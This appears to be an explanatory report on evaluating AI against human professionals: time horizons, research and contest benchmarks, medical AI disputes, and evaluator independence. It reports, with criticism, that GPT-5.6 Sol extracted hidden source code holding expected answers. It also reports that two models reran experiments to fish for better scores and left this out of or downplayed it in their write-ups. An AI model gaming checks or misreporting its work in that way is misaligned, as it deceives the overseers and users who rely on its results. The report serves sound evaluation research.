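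These estimates depend on who is timed as much as any other human baseline does. In its original 2025 study of time horizons, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 18 hours might take the maintainer between 1 and 3.6 hours. Employers can use the longer time to judge whether AI can handle a job they would hire a contractor to do, but the shorter time is a better guide to whether it can replace the person who knows the system. This difference also helps explain why AI looked so much less useful in METR's 2025 trial, which used maintainers, than in many coding tests.

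The average in the original study also leaves out failed attempts, which made up about half of the contractors' attempts at the longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for these failures, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. By this measure, METR had been understating AI's abilities. The horizons' growth rate changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the calculation. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the growth rate.

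Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people need for a task, though a reasonable measure of its difficulty for them, is only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI.

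Long tasks are also expensive to time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess the human times for its longest tasks than measure them. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's update of November 2026 added harder and longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that publicly available models were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. This result is more useful than a time horizon for anyone choosing between a person and an AI, because it directly compares their work on the same tasks. It is also good evidence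 that AI's success at coding is not just a product of developers' own tests, since METR accepts free access to models from developers but no money.

The AI systems did worse where success was harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's employees design tests for a living, so they may have been demanding judges, but they would also have been the ones using the designs.

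When a program checks answers automatically, an AI may satisfy the program without doing the task. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it hadn't done.

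### AI researchers against human researchers

Two tests from October 2026 compared AI with human AI researchers, and neither came from a company whose models it tested. Their results seem to conflict.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well human and AI researchers choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It contains eight research problems, such as improving how a language model learns from its training data. The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program. Nobody tells the agent whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt can take up to five days and use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

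The measure compares how much computing the experts and the model need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results differed so much between the eight tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the human experts several advantages that developers seldom offer. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the best attempt, whereas they averaged the models' scores over six runs. A developer gives its own system this last advantage when it publishes the score of the best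 of several AI versions.

Other rules favoured the models. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do so at work. The limit on computing also does not count thinking time, and a model can run for five days without a break. Spending favoured the humans, however, with each expert attempt costing $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, $9,123 pays for at most 77 hours of work.

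All eight tasks came with a clear, quick score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of them and retested two older models. Their efficiency fell to about half or less, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted these versions, so nobody knows whether people would have coped better. On the scored versions, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

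P-Zero Research, where Jaffe and Sherburn work, ran the study and paid the experts. The paper's main text names no outside funder. Both had earlier helped write MLE-bench, an OpenAI test of machine-learning skills. They keep the tasks secret so that AI models cannot learn the answers, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison with other experts.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought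 no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Each model had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Publishing the best of several versions inflates results in the same way, but here the AI did it without a developer's help. The write-ups also gave too little credit to the existing methods the models had drawn on.

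Newer models' training data probably covered the human method, but the models still did not match its full gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without naming it, while Fable 5.1 started to implement it but abandoned the attempt.

The test compares AI with the researchers who wrote one successful paper. Researchers who spent just as long on methods that didn't work had no paper for Epoch AI to use, so the test can't show how an AI compares with a typical researcher. It also covers only one invention. Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded mainly by grants, but it has done paid work for AI companies and built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money. The test's results didn't flatter OpenAI or Anthropic, so this history evidently didn't prevent an unwelcome finding.

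The two tests' results can be reconciled because TasteVal rewards improvement on a set problem with a visible score, while Epoch AI wanted a new idea and a working version of it. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the AI systems' solutions by originality, and it found no component new to the literature in those solutions or in the experts'. An AI can therefore be more efficient than good researchers at the kind of work TasteVal sets and still fall well short of an unusually original paper.

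### Contests that the developer does not set

In programming contests, outsiders rather than the developer write the problems, keep them secret until the start, set the time limit and decide which answers are correct. The human participants have usually qualified by beating thousands of others, and they badly want to win, unlike some of the lawyers in the Vals study.

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2025 and also entered an AI system in the event's "heuristic" division. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests that attract many of the world's best competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants spend ten hours improving their solution to a single problem that has no known perfect answer. That year, they had to guide robots across a grid in as few steps as possible. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won with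 a score about 9.5% above that of OpenAI's system, which came second.

OpenAI, the sponsor, lost, which is good evidence that AtCoder scored the contest honestly. But OpenAI did not need to win to benefit, because second place among some of the world's best contest programmers and a close match between a human and a machine were both excellent publicity. A sponsor is more likely to influence whether such an event takes place, and in what format, than how it is scored. Ten hours may have suited the AI better than ten days would have. When Liu, Mang and colleagues re-ran a longer contest, as described earlier, the best humans overtook the AI agents only after several days. The final also had only one problem, and a different one might easily have changed the ranking.

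The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku that September, had 12 problems. Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The best of 139 teams, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's solved 10, both under the organisers' supervision but outside the official ranking. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong answer to a problem it later solves, so the eight wrong answers would have added 160 minutes. That would not have changed the order, because the ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved before it considers time.

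This is a rare comparison between AI and a team, but the two sides had very different resources. Three students with one keyboard have to take turns typing, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once. OpenAI combined GPT-5 with an unreleased experimental model that helped choose which answers to submit. Neither OpenAI nor Google announced how much computing its system had used, which matters because repeated attempts can turn a weak solver into a strong one. If a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The system then has to recognise the right answer, which is easier with code than with most work because it can run each program on test cases before submitting.

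Results from mathematics illustrate the value of official judging. OpenAI and Google each reported that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and earned 35 of 42 points. Google had the olympiad's own graders mark its system's proofs. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

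The choice of graders apparently made little difference to the result, because a proof is either sound or not, and OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check. It could still have mattered, since the threshold for a gold medal that year was exactly 35 points and losing one point would have reduced the result to silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which outsiders did not have. Luong had a competitor's interest in saying so, but the point is fair, because graders chosen by a developer may be honest and still be slightly more lenient than the official ones about a missing step.

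Even the official graders could confirm only that the proofs were correct. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisers could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated how much such details can change a result by imagining an olympiad in which students had days instead of hours, worked as a team, received hints from their coach and handed in only their best attempts. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then win gold. If the team did badly, the coach could withdraw it, and the public would hear only about the successes. AI developers who enter unofficially can also keep poor results from the public.

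Customers cannot always buy the systems that win medals. Soon after the 2025 olympiad, researchers from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich gave the same six problems to models that were already on sale. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal, even though the researchers let each model produce many solutions and pick one. Models have improved a lot since then, but buyers of any new system need to know whether it is the one that competed and whether they would get the same amount of computing.

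Contests also resemble some programming jobs much more than others. A contest problem states everything the programmer needs, automatic tests determine whether the program works, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. GitHub's JavaScript server task was of this kind. The jobs in METR's 2025 trial involved large, old codebases and reviewers who could reject a working solution because it was hard to read. A company that needs many small, well-specified programs can learn something from an ICPC score, but a company that maintains a million lines of code would learn more by giving the AI a few months of its own past bug reports and asking the code's maintainers to judge the repairs.

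## Disclosure, access and the right to publish

Readers usually know who ran a developer's comparison. OpenAI put its name on GDPval, for example, and Microsoft put its name on the medical study. But readers who know about a developer's interest still can't see the unpublished results or repeat the work. Several disputes since 2024 have been about what else readers and evaluators need.

### The JAMA essay

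The *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and Khosla came out in August 2026 and had four authors. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which offers primary care online, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports. Emanuel, the lead author, is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emanuel teaches.

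JAMA disclosed all of this. An openly hostile article in The Medical Republic complains that the journal did not warn readers how these interests might bias the argument. The oncologist Vinay Prasad thought the authors had declared too much. Their list included a fee for a lecture at a university hospital, and he argued that disclosing everything hides what is relevant. He says most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would welcome a rebuttal beside every such article by someone without a conflict. This would help readers more than a longer list, because whoever writes the rebuttal has to examine the evidence.

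The essay's claims also spread without the declaration. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) identifies Emanuel as a former White House adviser and does not mention either Khosla. The Medical Republic points out that JAMA's press release called the essay, an opinion piece, a "peer-reviewed study", and that *Forbes* then reported "new research".

*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a separate opinion piece from Khosla Ventures, discloses Vinod Khosla's interest more usefully. It mentions the investment in his son's company, Curai, in the main text, next to the claim it affects. But it describes Curai as a company in which doctors supervise AI, which makes the investment sound like a reason to favour supervision. According to Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Curai's chief executive has said that he founded the company to prove that AI could outperform humans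 at the core thinking work of medicine. A person can hold such a belief without owning shares, and standard disclosure forms don't cover it.

### The conflicts inside the citations

The essay's authors argued that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They cited these results, among others:

- In 159 simulated consultations, expert doctors judged Google's AMIE favourably 97% of the time on drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for human doctors.
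- OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors on 302 of them.
- Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right about four times as often as doctors and spent 19.1% less on tests.
- In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

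The authors treated Microsoft's results more carefully than Microsoft's announcement did, since both of their figures match a single version of MAI-DxO, the budget-conscious one. Medical Economics also mentions the ban on outside help alongside the result.

However, two of the four results come from developers' own studies. The human baseline for o3 probably does too, because Google's earlier test of AMIE also had 20 doctors and 302 cases. If so, the 15.9% comes from the doctors' first attempt, before they could look anything up. Readers of the essay can find out that Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI, but they would have to open each cited study to learn who paid for it and what the doctors were allowed to use.

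The choice of studies also matters. The paper set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Yet it relied on a trial in which GPT-4, also an old model by then, scored 92% alone while doctors using it scored 76%. This is partly defensible because a newer model will usually do at least as well as an older one, so an older model's win is still relevant even though its loss may not be. But the same reasoning lets reviewers discard unfavourable studies and keep favourable ones, including any that AI won because the comparator was weak. Reviewers can avoid this by pre-registering their rules for including studies.

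### What the critics and the authors said

Critics raised objections that did not depend on who wrote the essay. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the studies did not involve real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agreed that too few studies had taken place in real clinics, but told Southwick that unsettled rules on oversight, liability and payment were holding such studies back.

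Ranji objected in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test, rather than whether patients get better. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it isn't direct evidence about AI working alone, but it does show that AI can improve the steps in care without improving patients' outcomes.

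The most detailed exchange was with the physician Robert Wachter, who agreed that AI often outperforms doctors when someone supplies "a curated set of facts" but doubted that it could get those facts from patients. In an Oxford study, AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received the written cases. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who objected that these laypeople were describing someone else's illness. They argued that a person with the worst headache of their life would not tell the AI that it was merely a bad one.

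Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cited a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned patients and its recommendations were rated better than the doctors' final ones. This is a strong reply to the complaint about simulations. But K Health, the company behind the AI, funded the study, the graders knew which recommendations were the AI's, and it is unknown whether the doctors had read them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's description omits all three facts. These facts don't make the result false, but they are more useful to readers than a list of Emanuel's lecture fees.

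EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of doctors said doctors should keep the final say over AI's recommendations. But members of almost any profession would probably say the same about their own work.

### OpenEvidence and its academic critics

Developers also accuse academics of undisclosed interests. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a comparison of AI tools in *Nature Medicine*. They found general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The study did not compare AI with doctors, but the dispute that followed could arise just as easily over a study that did.

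Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company said that the authors had asked for access to its software to power an in-house medical AI and build a competing product, that it had refused, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared". Oermann declined to comment beyond saying that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of its institution and the journal.

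The public facts don't show whether the allegation is true. The authors first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but that date doesn't show whether the request came before they planned the study. Publishing the request, with its date, would help. If the allegation is true, the authors should have described the hospital's project as a relevant interest, even if nobody intended to sell the product. That interest still would not explain why blinded doctors preferred the general models' answers.

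OpenEvidence's objections to the method are easier to check. The researchers began with 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, and had three AI models judge the answers. The journal's reviewers pointed out that these questions may have been in the general models' training data. OpenAI, which made one of the competing systems, also created HealthBench, a conflict that the researchers' own declarations would not reveal. In response to the reviewers, the team added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, and three blinded doctors rated each answer. This was a good correction, but the team published only a sample of the new questions. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the results, which is a valid objection whatever the researchers' motives were.

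A later preprint reached the opposite conclusion and ranked OpenEvidence first. According to its disclosure statement, none of the authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from another vendor, adds that this preprint took its questions from OpenEvidence's platform, while the NYU questions came from users of the other kind of tool. If so, the questions in each study may have favored the tool that ranked first.

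In July OpenEvidence (2026) announced a favourable result from what it called an "independent Stanford-Harvard study". The preprint, which may or may not be that study, shows how little the word "independent" can guarantee. A company may supply the questions, run part of the data collection and pay the graders even if it employs none of the authors. A useful declaration would therefore list each decision in the study and say who made it.

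### FrontierMath: disclosure that came late

Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding the same day in a revised version of its paper.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. He admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Some of them later said they might not have taken part if they had known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Because its training data was private, outsiders could not check whether it kept that agreement, though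 it may well have done so.

In January 2025 Epoch AI published its terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and answers, except for the answers to a set of 50 that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work.

Holding back the answers to 50 problems is a better safeguard than a promise, because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. But 50 problems are too few to reveal modest cheating. If a model's true score is 25%, the standard error is about 6 points on the 50 problems and about 3 points on the 250. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of nearly 7 points (√(6.1² + 2.7²)), so it has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If a developer's model had learned a tenth of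 the answers, the cheating would probably go undetected.

Epoch AI's own testing has been more informative. In April 2025 it ran the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. That model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI had misused the answers. But because Epoch AI could run the test itself and publish the result, customers learned that the product they could buy scored well below the headline figure.

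### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can have excellent access and still be unable to show readers what it found. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

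Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because publishing the details of a faster research method would give them to every competitor, including careless ones. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed, and perhaps Anthropic's own staff couldn't either.

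Rapid progress attracts investors but also counts towards the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so it isn't obvious which result would have suited the company. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on the progress it expected and its overall pace rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company therefore accepted METR's general direction five days after the assessment, without conceding that its current models had already met the threshold.

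METR's conclusions contradicted Anthropic, which had given it access, and this is good evidence that Anthropic did not control them. METR also told readers that the most informative evidence was missing, so they know that the estimate is a judgement based partly on material METR could not publish. However, another evaluator would not be able to confirm the estimate from the published report. Anthropic could solve this by showing the redacted material privately to a second evaluator that METR had not chosen.

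### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can seldom work out what to ask for from documents alone, so they also rely on conversations with staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

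The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

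Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be authorised to brief an evaluator and still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Either way, other employees who can't tell which messages to an evaluator are safe will probably send fewer, and the evaluator will then learn mainly what the company's official representatives choose to present.

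### Arrangements that would make an evaluator independent

Each of these disputes suggests a term that an evaluator could ask for before it starts work. None is sufficient alone.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Several developers, customers or governments pay into one fund, which pays the evaluators | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
| Assignment by a third party | An outside body picks the evaluator for each study | Few organisations have the necessary skills |
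| Fixed fees | The evaluator earns the same whatever it finds | It may still soften a report to win more work |
| No veto over publication | The developer may correct facts by a deadline but can't block the report | It can refuse access next time |
| Limited redaction | The developer may remove only agreed kinds of information, and a public log lists each cut | Readers still can't see the evidence |
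| Protection for staff | The contract says what employees may discuss and forbids retaliation | An employer can give another reason for a dismissal |

These arrangements depend on one another. A fixed fee, for example, still leaves an evaluator with a reason to favor the developer if the developer chooses who runs the next study. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 per study, and a harsh report cuts its chance of being hired again from 80% to 30%. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an average of $200,000 in future fees, even though the fee for the current study doesn't change. If a third party assigns the next study without regard to the last result, that cost disappears.

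An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides direct evidence that such terms work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians recheck a sample of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several terms at once and added a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so the experiment can't show which term mattered most. The rechecks may have been essential, and they are harder for AI because no instrument can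 measure the right answer.

A redaction log could give the length of each cut, the type of information removed, the reason, and whether the evaluator agreed. A count of blacked-out lines would not be enough. The evaluator should also be free to say whether the missing material strengthens or weakens its conclusion. METR partly did this in its statement about the most informative evidence. A neutral reader with access to the full text could settle disagreements over cuts, since a developer can call almost anything commercially sensitive.

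California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to deal with it. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so a contract would have to protect staff who make them. The contract could also require that disputed messages go to an outside arbiter before the company disciplines anyone.

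### Existing standards and bodies

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared minimum helps small evaluators by making it harder for a developer to offer access to whichever of them accepts the worst terms. But evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, adopting it is voluntary, and it can't oblige a developer to give anyone access. A developer that dislikes the conditions can hire a consultancy that doesn't follow them.

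The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outside audits of leading developers to become routine. It designs standards and leaves the audits to others, so it doesn't need to please the companies to win their business. Its proposed scale has four levels of assurance, ranging from limited outside testing much like current practice to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. Stating the level would stop a company from describing a week of restricted testing as an audit, but AVERI cannot require audits. It has accepted donations from current and former employees of AI companies, though not from executives. These donations are a much weaker tie than company funding, but AVERI should keep declaring them.

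Government institutes have public budgets, so they don't need company money. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, in some cases before release. They can also examine classified risks, which private evaluators usually can't. But they have depended largely on voluntary agreements for early access, and they don't publish everything they find.

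Governments also have a stake in the results. In September 2025, the US center published a comparison that put American models ahead of those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to celebrate American dominance. In July 2025, the British government signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore using its models in public services and to attract investment. Neither fact shows that officials changed a test result. But in a study of whether AI can replace civil servants or nurses, a government would be like a customer hoping to save money.

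The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer can't simply decline, as it can with METR. But this power is for checking compliance with the law and investigating serious risks, and a claim that a model outperforms lawyers or doctors would rarely justify using it.

Evaluators need less help from developers to test claims comparing AI systems with human professionals than to do safety research, because they can often buy the product. Vals AI's second legal report included ordinary ChatGPT, which anyone can use. Buying a product doesn't give evaluators the developer's special prompts or unreleased versions, so they may not be able to reproduce the developer's headline figure. They can still measure what customers get and publish the result without asking permission, unless the terms of use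 forbid it.

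## A protocol for an independent comparison

Most of the methods needed for a fair comparison between AI and professionals already exist, but in separate fields. Radiology has a standard design for studies with many doctors and many cases, medical journals have reporting checklists, and some psychologists have designed experiments jointly with their critics. An evaluator working under the funding and publication terms described above could combine them in the following order.

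### Register the question, the margin and the analysis

Before collecting any data, the evaluator publishes a plan that specifies whether the study will test AI alone, AI as an aid or AI against a team. The plan also fixes the main measure, the rule for ties, the reasons for excluding data and the analysis. Because the evaluator writes the plan, the developer can't register the design that suits it best.

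The plan also needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter to the people who use the work. Those users should choose it, because a developer would prefer a small margin and a professional association would prefer a large one.

The measure and the margin have to be chosen before the comparison begins, because the same results can look different under different measures. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus set a team of ten AI bots against a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about future events. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which suggests a clear human victory. But many of the bots' wins were larger, so the professionals' average lead was only 1.25 points, which suggests a near draw.

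The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' lead ran from −2.37 to 4.87 points. The two teams were therefore practically equal under an equivalence margin of 5 points, but the result was inconclusive under a margin of 4. Metaculus rightly warned readers not to confuse a statistically insignificant difference with a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller lead for the professionals the following season, 0.26 points.

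Publishing a detailed plan could reveal the tasks, so an evaluator could publish most of it and deposit the sensitive parts with an outside body. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, includes a similar option. Developers who follow it state what results would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

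### Draw tasks from a pool that practitioners define

Practitioners should define the task pool because they know what their job includes. But they would also benefit from a test full of tasks that AI does poorly, so they should write a rule that anyone could apply, such as "every contract the department received in March", and let a computer draw the tasks at random. This prevents either side from skewing the mix of tasks. In the earlier worked calculation, changing that mix was enough to reverse the result.

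A random draw of tasks will include vague requests with missing information, and the evaluator should leave them as they are. Someone who knows the background can answer questions from a prepared file, so that the professionals and the AI get the same answers. Some tasks will be unusable, for example because a client refuses permission. The evaluator should count these and describe how they differ from the rest.

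### Recruit people who do the work, and pay them for quality

Participants should currently do this kind of work regularly, and a qualification alone doesn't guarantee that they do. For radiology, *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* similarly calls for images from the patients on whom doctors would use the test, and for radiologists typical of those who would read it in practice.

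The number of participants matters as much as their experience. In a multi-reader study, the usual design for comparing types of scan, several doctors each read many cases so that researchers can separate differences between doctors from differences between cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example based on heart scans. With five doctors, researchers need 213 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference in accuracy if their conclusion is to apply to doctors in general, but only 126 if it applies just to those five. With three doctors, even 2,000 cases are too few for a conclusion about doctors in general.

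Anyone who claims that AI beats "doctors" or "lawyers" is making a claim about the whole profession, which requires a larger sample of professionals than a claim about the particular people tested. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reports that when researchers average doctors' scores, they almost always calculate the confidence interval from the number of cases and ignore the number of doctors. This makes the interval too narrow.

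Pay should depend partly on graded quality, because a flat fee gives people little reason to check their work and a fee per task encourages them to rush. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented study that pays experts $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus up to $200 for a high score. For someone who works all eight hours, that bonus is at most one eighth of their hourly earnings, which is probably too little to change how hard they work. A fifth or a quarter would be safer. The evaluator should also ask participants afterwards how much effort they made.

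### Test several ways of working, and record the time

The study should test professionals alone, with their normal references, with AI, and in teams where teams normally do the job. It should also test the AI alone on the same tasks. Each condition is an **arm** of the study. Including every arm prevents a developer from making one comparison and advertising the result as if it came from another.

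PI-CAI, an international study of AI that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans, illustrates how the result can depend on the conditions in which the doctors work. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes how the researchers registered their protocol and had an advisory board of experts in radiology, urology and AI. On 400 scans, the AI was more accurate than the average of 62 radiologists. The researchers also compared it, on 1,000 scans, with the readings that doctors had made in routine practice, when they knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. When the AI was set to find the same share of significant cancers as these doctors, it correctly cleared 68.9% of the other patients and the doctors cleared 69.0%. A study with only the first comparison would have reported simply that the AI did better. The two comparisons used different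 measures and different sets of scans, however, so the history and colleagues may not explain the whole change.

In radiology, the same doctor often reads the same case under two conditions, at least a month apart to limit how much they remember from the first reading. When there are plenty of tasks, it is simpler to give each person different tasks in each condition and randomise the order.

Professionals with AI often score close to AI alone, so detecting a difference between them takes many more tasks than comparing professionals with AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) bases its sample size on an earlier study in which people scored 80.6%, AI 87.7% and the two together 89.3%. It estimates that 250 tasks would be enough to compare people with AI, but that comparing the combination with AI alone would take 1,500. An evaluator who can't run that many should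 say in the plan that this comparison will be only a rough estimate.

The evaluator can have software save each person's work after, say, 15, 30 and 60 minutes and again when they finish, rather than set one time limit. Graders mark the saved versions without knowing which is which. Each department can then use the score closest to the time its own staff would spend. This method slightly underrates people at the early points, because someone who has two hours may spend the first 15 minutes reading. Giving a small group a real 15-minute deadline would show by how much.

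### Freeze the AI system

The developer receives practice tasks from the same pool as the test tasks and can tune its system on them however it likes. Before the computer draws the test tasks, the developer gives the evaluator one version to run, with its prompts and tools. This prevents the developer from publishing the best of several versions or complaining that an outsider used its product badly.

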